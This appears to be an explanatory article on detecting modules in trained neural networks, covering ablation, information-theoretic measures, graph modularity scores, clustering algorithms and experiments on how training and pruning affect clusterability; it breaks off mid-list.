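# Finding modules in trained neural networks with graph modularity and the information bottleneck

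## What counts as a module inside a trained network?

The modularity of an artificial neural network is the degree to which it divides into parts that each do their own job. Engineers choose the network's layout, and training then adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs are good enough. Usually nobody assigns jobs to parts, so finding out whether such parts exist requires looking for them in the trained network.

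Researchers look for modules mainly because a large network is too much to understand in one piece. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, point out that analysts could inspect each module of a modular network and combine what they learn to explain the whole. Modularity would also have a practical use, because techniques that edit a single fact in a language model or suppress one unwanted behaviour work best if changing one part does not affect the others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, list model editing and safety interventions among the applications based on the assumption that parts can be changed separately.

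### Units, weights and graphs

A *unit* is the smallest part that a given study treats as one thing. In the simplest networks, it is an artificial neuron. The neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a *weight*, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is its *activation*. Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a function that turns negative sums into zero. Inputs of 3 and 4 give it an activation of 2, and inputs of 1 and 4 give it an activation of 0. Activations change with every input, even after training has fixed the weights.

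In image networks, the unit is usually a channel, the output of a small filter that slides across the whole picture. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, have attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks, which are layers of ordinary neurons. How finely one divides the network matters a good deal. The models in Li and Subramani's main experiments, with roughly two to four billion parameters, have 234 to 1,188 heads and blocks, but 229,376 to 350,208 neurons inside the blocks.

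A *graph* of a network has a node for each unit and edges between the nodes, each with a number for the strength of the connection. Filan and colleagues put an edge between two neurons in adjacent layers and use the absolute value of the weight as its strength. For two channels, they add up the absolute values of the weights in the filter slice that connects them. In a transformer, each head or block reads from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it, so any component can influence any later one and the graph needs edges that skip layers. A graph built only from weights doesn't show how active the units are on real inputs, so a connection counts in full even if the unit it comes from outputs zero on all of them.

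### Structural and functional modules

A *structural module* is a group of units with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest of the network. A computer can check this from the graph alone, without running the network. A *functional module* is defined by its behaviour, as a group of units that performs an identifiable job and that one can remove, or keep on its own, without much effect on other jobs.

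A toy network makes the two easy to compare. It takes four numbers, a, b, c and d, and computes two unrelated outputs, a + b and c + d. Its four hidden units copy a, b, c and d, in that order. The first output adds units 1 and 2, and the second adds units 3 and 4. The graph has two pieces with no edge between them, so units 1 and 2 belong to one structural module and units 3 and 4 to another.

Whether these are functional modules as well is a question for *ablation*, which means removing a unit's contribution and watching what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe several variants: one can overwrite the activation with zero, with its average over a dataset, or with the value it takes on a different input. They consider the average slightly more principled than zero, since there is nothing special about an activation of zero. With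 a = 2, b = 3, c = 4 and d = 3, zero ablation of the toy network gives these outputs:

| Ablated units | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 7 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 only | 3 | 7 |

A group is *necessary* for a job if removing the group degrades the job, and *sufficient* if the group alone reproduces it. Units 1 and 2 are both necessary and sufficient for the first answer, and units 3 and 4 for the second. The middle rows show what neuroscientists call a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one function and spares the other, and damage to a second part does the reverse. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) calls this the gold standard for establishing modularity.

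Part of a network can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it, or the reverse. Unit 1 is necessary for the first answer but far from sufficient. If we add two spare units that also copy a and b, and the first output takes the larger of the two sums, units 1 and 2 remain sufficient but are no longer necessary, because removing them changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with AND and OR gates. Real transformers also contain spares, called "backup" heads, which take over when ablation silences the head that normally does the job. The two tests can also pick out parts of very different sizes. A *circuit* is the part of a network that suffices to reproduce the network's behaviour on a given task. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the circuits for its task were often large and spread out, but that cutting just the 20 top-ranked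 connections reduced faithfulness, a measure of how much of the original behaviour survives, to below 0.1 in all four models.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained real networks very similar to the toy one to output a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. They then froze the weights and learned a mask that kept only those needed for the first sum. With the mask on, a feedforward network got the first sum right 100% of the time and the second 1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among a hundred answers. With the mask inverted to remove exactly those weights, accuracy was 94% on the second sum and 20% on the first. A recurrent network separated the sums more cleanly, with corresponding figures of 100% and 2%. The separate inputs and outputs favoured such a split, but both sums are the same operation on the same range of numbers, which should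 favour reusing one set of weights for both. The trained networks nevertheless shared few weights between the sums.

In language models the outcome seems to depend on the choice of unit. Ablating every neuron in turn would take too long, so researchers ablate only the units with the highest *attribution*, an estimate, usually computed from gradients, of how much each unit affected an output. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) did this for 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. Disabling the top 0.1% of neurons for one task cut accuracy by 25.9% on average on other tasks in the same domain (arithmetic and logic, say) and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

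Li and Subramani found much less selectivity when they removed whole heads and blocks from smaller models. Removing any units hurts a network's performance somewhat, so they compared each ablation with the removal of a random set of the same size and make-up. On most tasks, removing the task's own components hurt more than removing random ones. But with one of their two attribution methods, removing a different task's components hurt almost as much as removing the task's own, to within 0.7 percentage points on average. A component can be necessary for one task because it is necessary for every task. When they removed individual neurons instead, they found selectivity again, but the highest-ranked neurons varied a great deal from one example of a task to the next.

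### Where structure and function part ways

Ablation can test a proposed group of units, but there are too many possible groups to test them all. Even 40 units have about a trillion subsets. This makes structure an appealing proxy for function, on the assumption that two groups that barely exchange signals are probably doing separate work. However, such groups can still do the same work, and groups that exchange many signals can do separate work.

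A network can have structurally separate parts whose functions overlap. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, joined two sub-networks of 100 neurons, gave each its own handwritten digit as input, and set a task that required them to exchange only one bit, whether a digit was odd or even. On two of their three measures, the sub-networks began to specialize in their own digits only when fewer than about 1% of the possible connections between them remained. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, again found only weak specialization in networks whose wiring was very modular. This may be partly because units are a poor guide to where a function is computed. Csordás and colleagues compare units to wires, because two functions can use the same units but different weights.

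*A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) calls structural modularity necessary but not sufficient for functional modularity. "Necessary" looks too strong. In a rebuilt version of the toy network, unit 1 computes a + c, unit 2 computes a − c, unit 3 computes b + d and unit 4 computes b − d. Half the sum of all four units is a + b, and half of (unit 1 − unit 2 + unit 3 − unit 4) is c + d. The answers are as good as before, but the strongest grouping in the graph now puts unit 1 with unit 2, which share the inputs a and c, and unit 3 with unit 4, which share b and d. Each group contributes to both jobs. Ablating unit 1 alone changes both answers, from 5 and 7 to 2 and 4.

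The two computations are still separate, but they lie along combinations of units. Setting the sums (unit 1 + unit 2) and (unit 3 + unit 4) to zero, while leaving the corresponding differences unchanged, removes only the first answer. Saha and colleagues found this in recurrent networks they trained on eleven cognitive tasks. For two unrelated tasks, in networks with a smooth activation function, their score for double dissociation was 0.00 when they ablated individual units. It rose to 0.37 when they first looked for a rotation that separated the tasks, and to 0.47 when they allowed more general linear combinations. *Superposition* is the storage of more features than there are units, so that each unit takes part in several. It is related but different, because a network can have it with or without separable jobs.

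In *Principles of Modularity, Regularity, and Hierarchy for Scalable Systems*, the engineer Hod Lipson defines functional modularity as "the structural localization of function". Measuring it means finding how much a system's function depends on the elements of a chunk of the system, and then what that dependency itself depends on. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) quotes the criterion that a chunk is less modular "the more that the dependency *itself* depends on elements outside the chunk".

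In calculus, the first dependency is a derivative and the second is a second derivative, taken with respect to two elements. If we measure function in the original toy network by the sum of the two answers' squared errors, the effect of nudging unit 1 depends on the current value of unit 2, because both feed the same sum, and the second derivative for that pair is 2. The effect does not depend on unit 3 or unit 4, so those second derivatives are 0. The test therefore recovers the right two groups. In the rebuilt network, however, the same calculation pairs unit 1 with unit 3 and unit 2 with unit 4, which matches neither job. Lipson's definition is probably the best short statement of what a module ought to be, but applying it still requires choosing the elements first.

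### Measuring information in bits

Another way to describe what part of a network does is to measure how much information its activations contain about something else, such as the correct answer. This requires three quantities from information theory.

*Entropy* measures uncertainty. *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) describes it as the average number of bits needed to encode a variable. The formula is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where the sum is over the possible values x. If a picture is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, the entropy of the label is 1 bit. If three pictures in four show cats, the entropy is only 0.81 bits, because a guess of "cat" is usually right.

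*Mutual information* is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another, measured in bits. It is written I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. In the earlier example with equal numbers of cats and dogs, suppose that a unit is either on or off and indicates the right animal three times in four, for cats and dogs alike. Looking at the unit reduces the uncertainty about the label from 1 bit to 0.81 bits, so the unit carries 0.19 bits about the label. If it were right only half the time, it would carry none.

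*KL divergence* measures how much one probability distribution differs from another: D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)). It is zero when the two are equal. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 3/4 and "dog" 1/4, and after an ablation gives each 1/2. The divergence of the original output from the damaged one is 0.75 × log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.5, or 0.19 bits. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.21 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite if the second distribution gives zero probability to an outcome that the first allows.

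The value 0.19 appears twice because mutual information equals the average KL divergence between beliefs about X after seeing Y and beliefs before. *Broadcast Congested Clique* (2019) states this identity in general form. In the example, seeing the unit moves the odds on the label from 1:1 to 3:1.

### Two questions to put to a network

Two families of methods look for modules with these tools. One, graph modularity, uses *community detection*, an algorithm that divides a graph of the network's units into densely linked groups. It then rates the division with a number such as the modularity score or the normalized cut, often compared with a shuffled version of the same network. This doesn't require specifying a task in advance. The edges don't have to be weights either. Lange and colleagues, for example, link units that respond alike across inputs or have similar effects on the output. The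 groups have no labels, so finding out what one does, if it does anything in particular, takes further work such as ablation.

Under the information bottleneck approach, a module is the part of a network that is enough for a given task. One chooses a *relevance variable*, such as the digit in a picture, and looks for the most compressed description that keeps the information about it. Béna and Goodman borrowed the idea in 2021 for one of their measures of specialization. They put a layer of five neurons between each sub-network and its output layer. Five neurons are enough to carry the identity of a digit but too few to carry much of the picture. They then retrained only the connections from those five neurons to the output and checked which digit they could read off. The relevance variable determines which information to keep, so a second task can select a different part of the same network,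 and the two parts may share units.

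## How does graph modularity divide a network into groups?

Graph modularity comes from network science, where researchers use it to find circles of friends, web pages on the same topic, or genes that work together. Applying it to a neural network takes five steps: choose the nodes, choose the edge weights, search for a division into groups, score the division, and compare the score with those of random graphs. Several of the method's weaknesses appear on any graph, not just neural networks.

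### From network to graph

The nodes are the units of the whole network or of a single layer. For networks of ordinary neurons, Filan and colleagues also include the input pixels and the output neurons. For convolutional networks, they leave out the input and the final fully connected layers. They drop any neuron left with no connections after *pruning* (deleting weights to make a network sparser), because their clustering algorithm would not run otherwise.

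The graph discards some information about the network. If the weight of an edge is the absolute value of a connection, a connection that strongly suppresses a neuron counts as much as one that strongly excites it. The edges have no direction, and the graph omits the biases, the constants that neurons add to their sums. Lange and colleagues use the similarity of two units as the edge weight. They build a separate graph for each hidden layer and set every unit's similarity to itself to zero.

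The example graph here has six nodes. A, B and C form a triangle, D, E and F form another, and a single edge connects C to D. All seven edges have weight 1. The *degree* of a node is the total weight of its edges, so C and D have degree 3 and the other nodes have degree 2.

### Two scores for a division

Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced the modularity score, Q, in 2004. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection* (2007), write it as

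Q = Σₛ [ lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)² ]

The sum is over the groups. L is the number of edges in the graph, lₛ is the number inside group s, and dₛ is the sum of the degrees of its nodes. If the edges have weights, total weights replace the counts. The first term is the share of edges that lie inside the group. The second is the share we would expect inside the group if we cut every edge in half and rejoined the halves at random, which keeps each node's degree the same.

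In the example, each triangle has 3 of the 7 edges and a total degree of 7, so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 5/28 to Q. Q for the two triangles is therefore 5/14, or about 0.357.

The normalized cut, or n-cut, comes from work by Jianbo Shi and Jitendra Malik on dividing images into regions. For groups X₁ to Xₖ it is

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

where W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) is the weight of the edges that leave group i and vol(Xᵢ) is the total degree of its nodes. One edge leaves each triangle, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7, about 0.286. Higher is better for Q and lower is better for the n-cut.

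| Division | Q | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| ABC, DEF | 0.357 | 0.286 |
| AB, CDEF | 0.122 | 0.700 |
| all six nodes together | 0 | 0 |
| six groups of one | −0.173 | 6 |

An undivided graph has an n-cut of zero, the best possible value, so the n-cut is useful only for comparing divisions into the same number of groups, k. The researcher has to choose k, and Filan and colleagues chose 12. Searching for the division with the highest modularity, Q, also determines the number of groups.

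Each group's term in the n-cut, W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ)/vol(Xᵢ), is the probability that a random walker starting in group i leaves it on the next step. The walker starts at a node chosen with probability proportional to its degree, then follows an edge chosen with probability proportional to its weight. The n-cut is the sum of these probabilities, and Filan and colleagues point out that dividing it by k gives their average. For the triangles, the average is 1/7.

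Before training, their networks of ordinary neurons had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4 with 12 groups. An n-cut of 10.3 means that a walker has, on average, about a 0.86 chance of leaving its group at each step. The networks had almost no group structure. If every step led to a random node, with chances proportional to degree, a walker in one of 12 equally large groups would leave it 11 times in 12, and the n-cut would be 11.

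When all k groups have the same total degree, Q = 1 − 1/k − (n-cut)/k. For the triangles, this is 1 − 1/2 − 1/7, or 5/14 again. An n-cut of 10.3 with 12 such groups corresponds to a Q of only 0.06.

The scores can diverge when the groups are unequal, because the n-cut gives equal weight to the chance of leaving each group. A few neurons with almost no connections to the rest of the network form a group that adds almost nothing to the sum. Filan and colleagues found this problem in some networks they had trained with a penalty on large weights. Small detached groups brought the n-cut close to zero, although the bulk of the network was no easier to divide. The researchers retrained those networks until the effect disappeared.

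### Searching for the best division

There are 203 ways to divide just six nodes into groups. Finding the best division of a large graph is NP-hard for both scores, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that does it quickly in every case. In practice, researchers accept a good division that may not be the best one.

Filan and colleagues use *spectral clustering* to look for a low n-cut. It turns the nodes into points in space and then groups the points:

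1. Write the edge weights into a matrix A, with the weight between nodes i and j in row i and column j. Write the degrees along the diagonal of a second matrix, D.
2. Compute the normalized Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A). Given a list with one number per node, this matrix subtracts from each node's number the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers.
3. Find the first k eigenvectors, the ones with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix merely multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is small, each node's number is close to the average for its neighbours, so the numbers change little within a dense group.
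4. Use each node's k numbers as its coordinates and apply k-means. This algorithm starts with k centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

For the two triangles, the first eigenvector has the same value at every node. The second has 1 at A and B, 0.59 at C, −0.59 at D and −1 at E and F. With k = 2, k-means puts the nodes with positive values in one group and those with negative values in the other.

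The method solves an easier problem than the original one, because an eigenvector can give a node any value between being in a group and being out of it. The sum of the first k eigenvalues is a lower bound on the n-cut (0.205 in the example, where the true minimum is 0.286), but turning the eigenvector values back into groups may miss the best division. The result of k-means also depends on where the centres start. Filan and colleagues normally tried 10 random starts, but used 100 for large image classifiers, where the clustering was less stable.

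The *Louvain algorithm* is a popular way to look for a grouping with high Q. *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) describes it in two phases. Every node starts in its own group. In the first phase, the algorithm visits the nodes one by one and moves each to the group that raises Q the most, or leaves it in place if no move raises Q. When no node has a move that raises Q, the second phase turns each group into a single node and adds up the edges between groups. The algorithm then repeats both phases on this smaller graph. In the example, joining A to B at the start raises Q by 0.102, while joining C to D raises it by only 0.051. Once the triangles have formed, merging them would lower Q by 0.357, so the algorithm stops.

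Louvain never splits a group after turning it into a node, so a group can stay in disconnected pieces. This can happen when a node that connects two halves of a group moves to another group. The halves may then have no edge between them, but the remaining nodes stay because moving any one of them alone would lower Q. Traag and colleagues tested Louvain on six large networks, including ones of web pages and scientific citations. Up to 25% of its groups were so badly connected that splitting them would have raised Q, and up to 16% were in separate pieces. Running Louvain again from its own result raised Q but left more groups in pieces.

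Their *Leiden algorithm* adds a refinement phase. Within each group, it starts again from single nodes and merges only those with good connections to the rest of the group, picking at random among the merges that raise the score. The resulting subgroups become the nodes of the smaller graph, so later moves can still separate them. Traag and colleagues prove that every group is connected after each run, and that with enough repetitions the algorithm reaches a division whose score can't be raised by moving any subset of a group elsewhere. After only one run, though, Leiden's groups were badly connected even more often than Louvain's. Connected groups matter when looking for modules in a neural network, because a group in two separate pieces is a poor candidate for a part that does one job.

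Lange and colleagues instead searched for a high Q by repeatedly splitting the units according to the signs of eigenvectors, as long as the splits raised Q. They then reassigned randomly chosen units one at a time, occasionally accepting a slightly lower Q to avoid getting stuck at a local maximum.

Louvain and Leiden can also optimize other scores. One is the *Constant Potts Model*:

H = Σ꜀ [ e꜀ − γ n꜀(n꜀ − 1)/2 ]

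Here e꜀ is the number of edges inside group c, n꜀ is its number of nodes, and γ is the *resolution parameter*, which the researcher chooses. A group has n꜀(n꜀ − 1)/2 pairs of nodes, so it adds to the score only if its density, the share of those pairs joined by an edge, is above γ. The two triangles score 6 − 6γ as separate groups and 7 − 15γ as one group, so separating them is better if γ is above 1/9. This is the density between the triangles, since one of the nine possible edges between them exists. Any γ between 1/9 and 1 therefore correctly separates the triangles. A higher γ generally leads to more, smaller groups.

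### How Q can hide small groups

Even a perfect search for the highest Q can return the wrong groups. Fortunato and Barthélemy consider a ring of 30 cliques, which are sets of nodes that all have edges to each other. Each clique has five nodes, and a single edge connects it to the next clique. The correct groups are the 30 cliques, but this division has a Q of 0.876, while merging neighbouring cliques in pairs gives 0.888.

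This happens because of the chance term. According to *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009), merging two groups raises Q when the number of edges between them exceeds d₁d₂/2L, the number expected by chance. Each clique in the ring has a total degree of 22, and the ring has 330 edges, so the expected number is 22 × 22/660, or 0.73. The single edge between neighboring cliques exceeds this, so merging them raises Q. In a ring of 20 such cliques, the expected number would be 1.1, and the cliques would stay separate. Whether merging two groups raises Q therefore depends on the size of the rest of the graph, even if the groups themselves stay the same.

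This is the *resolution limit*. Fortunato and Barthélemy calculate that maximizing Q can merge two groups joined by a single edge if each contains fewer than about √(L/2) edges. In the ring, this threshold is 12.8, and each clique contains ten edges. Groups joined by more edges can be merged even when they are much larger. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) describes the practical impact as large, because real graphs usually contain groups of very different sizes.

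Fortunato and Barthélemy also looked at five real networks, including the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, with 306 neurons and 2,345 connections. The highest Q they found for this network was 0.402, with four groups. Searching inside each group separately divided the network into 15 groups. This finer division had a lower Q, 0.361, even though all 15 groups met the condition for a module that Q is based on, which is having more internal edges than expected by chance.

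The resolution limit may not affect some neural networks. Good and colleagues altered the ring of cliques by spreading the same total weight evenly over weak edges between all pairs of cliques. Merging two cliques then lowered Q, no matter how many cliques there were. Fully connected layers with many small weights probably resemble this altered graph more than the ring, while heavily pruned networks are closer to the ring.

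### High scores by chance and near-ties

Fortunato and Barthélemy mention a rule of thumb that a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 usually indicates real modules. Three years earlier, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral gave a reason to distrust it in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*. They studied graphs in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge, so there are no real modules to find. With 200 nodes and a chance of 0.02, one can typically find a division into seven groups with about 36 internal edges each, whereas seven arbitrary groups would have about eight each. The better division has a Q of about 0.5, which is above the rule's threshold.

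The chance term in Q is an expectation for a division fixed in advance. It doesn't account for searching through an enormous number of divisions for the one that happens to have the most internal edges, so even a random graph can have a division that scores above 0. This effect is weaker in dense graphs. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, give a Q of about 0.17 for the best division of a random graph into two groups when every node has 20 edges. Q also tends to grow with the size of the graph. Good and colleagues show that it approaches 1 as the number of modules in a sparse graph grows, and they advise against comparing the scores of networks of different sizes.

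A fair comparison requires running the same search on random graphs of the same size. *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* gives a formula for the expected Q of such graphs. Filan and colleagues instead shuffle the weights within each layer of a trained network, cluster the result the same way, and repeat this 50 times. The shuffled networks keep the layers and the set of weights in each layer but lose the arrangement that training produced. The chance term in Q, by contrast, allows for edges that a layered network cannot have, such as one between two neurons in the same layer. Filan and colleagues then calculate how many standard deviations the real network's n-cut lies from the average of the shuffled ones, and estimate how often shuffling alone would give an n-cut as low. With 50 shuffles, that estimate cannot fall below 1/51, or about 0.02.

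Comparing a network with random graphs can show that it has some group structure, but not that the groups found are the right ones, because many other divisions can have nearly the same Q. If a graph has 20 equally large groups, merging any two of them lowers Q by at most 0.005. Even if the groups form a simple chain, there are 2¹⁹ (more than half a million) ways to merge neighbours or leave them apart, and the number grows quickly with more connections between groups. Good and colleagues conclude that the best division becomes harder to find as a network becomes more modular. They add that the problem tends to be worse for weighted graphs, so there is no obvious reason neural networks would avoid it.

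These near-ties matter because the divisions can differ in their largest groups as well as in small details. Good and colleagues sampled high-scoring divisions of the 482-node metabolic network of the bacterium *Treponema pallidum* using simulated annealing, a slow random search that sometimes accepts a worse division. Almost half of the disagreement between the sampled divisions came from the make-up of the two largest groups. The average density of groups varied less than half as much across Louvain's divisions of the same network as across the annealing samples. Two Louvain runs may thus agree because the algorithm explores few of the alternatives.

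### Several resolutions, repeated runs and block models

Researchers usually respond to the resolution limit by multiplying the chance term in Q by a resolution parameter and trying several values. In the ring of 30 cliques, any value above 1.36 gives the highest Q to a division that separates neighbouring cliques. However, higher values also split large groups. Lancichinetti and Fortunato give an example with two 13-node cliques and a larger group whose nodes have about 100 edges each, placed at random within the group. One edge connects each pair of groups. Once the large group has more than about 230 nodes, any value high enough to separate the cliques also splits the large group. Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues add in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach* that there is no known principle for choosing the value.

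The Constant Potts Model does better on the ring. It keeps the cliques apart for any γ between 1/25 and 1, however many cliques there are, because the score contains no term for the size of the whole graph. But γ is one threshold for the entire graph. If the connections between two dense groups are denser than those inside a sparse group elsewhere, no single γ can both separate the dense groups and keep the sparse group together.

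*Tolerating the Community Detection Resolution Limit with Edge Weighting* (2009) changes the edge weights before searching for groups. Good and colleagues explain that this can reduce the influence of edges between groups. The drawback for a graph of a neural network is that the edges no longer represent only the connection strengths the researcher set out to study.

When many high-scoring divisions are nearly tied, Good and colleagues suggest combining them. One can count how often each pair of nodes ends up in the same group and keep only the pairs that nearly always do. This can recover the 30 cliques in the ring, where there are two equally good ways to pair up neighbouring cliques. Over many unbiased runs, nodes in the same clique always share a group, while nodes in neighbouring cliques share one only about half the time. The method depends on sampling the good divisions fairly, which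 may be impractical in large networks because there are so many of them.

*Stochastic block models* are statistical models of a graph that can be used instead of Q to divide it into groups. Each node belongs to a group, and the chance of an edge between two nodes depends only on their groups. The physicist Tiago Peixoto judges a division by its description length, which is the number of bits needed to state the groups, the numbers of edges within and between them, and then which edges exist. Extra groups are worthwhile only if they shorten the description.

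The two triangles illustrate a simple version of this calculation. Without groups, stating that the graph has 7 edges takes 4 bits (the number could be anything from 0 to 15), and stating which of the 15 pairs of nodes they connect takes 12.7 bits, for a total of 16.7. With the triangles as groups, picking out this division from the 31 ways to form two groups takes 5.0 bits, stating the number of edges inside the groups and the number between them takes 6.1 bits, and identifying the connecting edge takes 3.2 bits. The total is 14.3 bits, 2.4 fewer than without groups, so the division is worth making.

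The random graph from Guimerà and colleagues fails the same test, even though its Q is about 0.5. The seven groups shorten the description of the edges by roughly 380 bits, but stating which group each of the 200 nodes belongs to takes roughly 530 bits, so the description without groups is shorter.

This makes block models the best of these responses to the problem of high scores by chance, but they help less with the other two problems. Good and colleagues note that block models can be slow to fit and can also have many near-ties, and that some methods of this kind have their own resolution limit. The groups they find also need not be modules, meaning dense clusters. Since neurons in the same layer have no edges to each other and connect to the same neighbouring layers, a block model of a neural network's weights may just return the layers.

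## Do groups of strongly connected neurons do separate jobs?

Training usually makes a network easier to divide into groups of strongly connected neurons, though the groups are only weakly separated. Ablation experiments show that some groups matter more than random groups of the same size, but there is little evidence that each does a recognizable job of its own.

### How much group structure training produces

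Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on either MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). They clustered each network when it had almost finished learning, then trained it further while pruning 90% of its weights, and clustered it again. They pruned because the pressure to keep connections few may be what makes biological networks modular.

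They compared each trained network's n-cut with the n-cuts of untrained networks and of 50 shuffled copies of the same network. The comparison with shuffled copies is stricter because training can leave a layer with a few large weights and many small ones, which makes the layer easier to divide even after shuffling.

Almost every trained network had a lower n-cut than the untrained ones. The exceptions were networks trained with an L1 penalty (on the absolute values of the weights) and then pruned. *Dropout*, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, lowered the n-cut and did the most to widen the gap between the networks and their shuffled copies. This is surprising because dropout encourages each neuron to spread its weights over many inputs in case some of them vanish, which might be expected to blur any groups. The L1 penalty and the L2 penalty (on the squares of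 the weights) both lowered the n-cut before pruning but not after it, and both made the networks compare worse with their shuffled copies. They seem to have changed the distribution of weights without sorting them into groups.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a forerunner of this study, shows how small the differences are. The researchers divided each network into 4 groups instead of 12 and made 320 shuffled copies. They trained and pruned ten networks for each row of the table below. Their third dataset was CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and they converted the photographs to greyscale.

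| Dataset | Dropout | Average n-cut, trained | Average n-cut, shuffled | Networks below all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | no | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| Digits | yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothes | no | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothes | yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Photographs | no | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| Photographs | yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

Untrained networks had n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45. For digits without dropout, the shuffled copies show most of the same drop, so most of the drop comes from pruning and the mix of weights. For clothes with dropout, nearly half of the drop comes from the arrangement of the weights. Even in those networks, a random walker has on average a 43% chance of leaving its group at each step, compared with about 60% before training. The researchers call the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".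 Training can also arrange the weights in a way that weakens the groups. Five of the ten photograph networks without dropout had a higher n-cut than every one of their shuffled copies.

The groups in the pruned networks depend partly on which connections survive pruning and partly on how strong those connections are. The researchers showed this by shuffling only the non-zero weights in copies of the networks, which keeps the pattern of connections. These copies had lower n-cuts than fully shuffled ones, so pruning had removed connections in a way that helped groups form. The trained networks had lower n-cuts than both kinds of copy.

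The results are less consistent in convolutional networks. Filan and colleagues trained a version of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Without pruning, these networks were no easier to divide than untrained ones. Pruning lowered the n-cut unless the L2 penalty was the only other constraint, but most of the pruned networks were still no easier to divide than their shuffled copies. The exceptions were those trained with dropout, with or without the L2 penalty. In a much smaller convolutional network for digits and clothes, pruning did not make the network easier to divide than its shuffled copies. The L2 penalty did so before pruning, which is the reverse of its effect in networks of ordinary neurons.

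Filan and colleagues also clustered six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. All six had lower n-cuts than 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. They included VGG-16 and the larger VGG-19, so the architecture alone can't explain the poor results on CIFAR-10. The comparison with shuffled copies shows that group structure exists, but it may still be weak. Only Inception-V3 had a notably low n-cut in absolute terms, probably because its designers built it from parallel branches.

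### Whether separate jobs create the groups

Filan and colleagues suspected that groups form when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they squeezed two pictures side by side into the space of one. In one dataset, both halves belonged to the same class, and the network had to name it. In the other, each half belonged to a random class numbered from 0 to 9, and the network had to add the two numbers modulo 10. The sum task suits a division of labour in which some neurons process the left half, some process the right and others combine the results.

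Networks trained on sums had n-cuts further below those of their shuffled copies than networks trained on matching halves did, but the n-cuts themselves were no lower. Among convolutional networks, which received the two pictures in separate input channels, those trained on sums were somewhat easier to divide by both standards. Training a network to compute several polynomials at once also encouraged groups to form, while training on a simple mixture of two datasets had no clear effect. These results modestly support the idea that the groups do separate jobs. A low n-cut shows that a good division exists, but not whether the groups correspond to the two halves.

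An experiment with random noise counts against a simple link between groups and jobs. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes networks trained on 3,000 pictures of noise with random labels, which a network can learn only by memorizing them. Without dropout, all ten networks memorized the labels, and each had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies. Their average n-cut was 1.88, the same as for the networks that had learned to recognize clothes. With dropout, the networks failed to memorize the labels, and only three of ten had lower n-cuts than all their shuffled copies. With 60,000 noise pictures, the networks learned nothing, and none had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies.

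The groups seem to come from learning, since the same training procedure does not produce them when the network fails to learn. But they can form even when the training data contains no sub-tasks, because random labels have no natural division into jobs. A cluster in a network that classifies real pictures could therefore have formed for reasons unrelated to what its neurons do.

### What happens when researchers ablate the clusters

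Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the clusters directly. They divided each network into 16 clusters, or 32 for ImageNet networks, and split every cluster by layer, because layers at different depths tend to represent different things. They compared each resulting group with 19 random sets of the same number of neurons from the same layer. They repeated the comparison with clusters based on correlated activations and found no clear advantage for either kind of cluster.

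They looked for two properties. A group is *important* if ablating it lowers accuracy, and *coherent* if its neurons respond to related features of the input. They measured coherence in several ways:

- They ablated the group and took the gap between the classes with the largest and smallest losses of accuracy. A group that serves to recognize cats should hurt cats much more than trucks.
- They used *feature visualization*, in which an algorithm adjusts an image until it excites the whole group as strongly as possible. If a single image can excite all the neurons strongly, they probably detect related things.
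- They fed that image to the network and checked whether it pointed clearly to one class.

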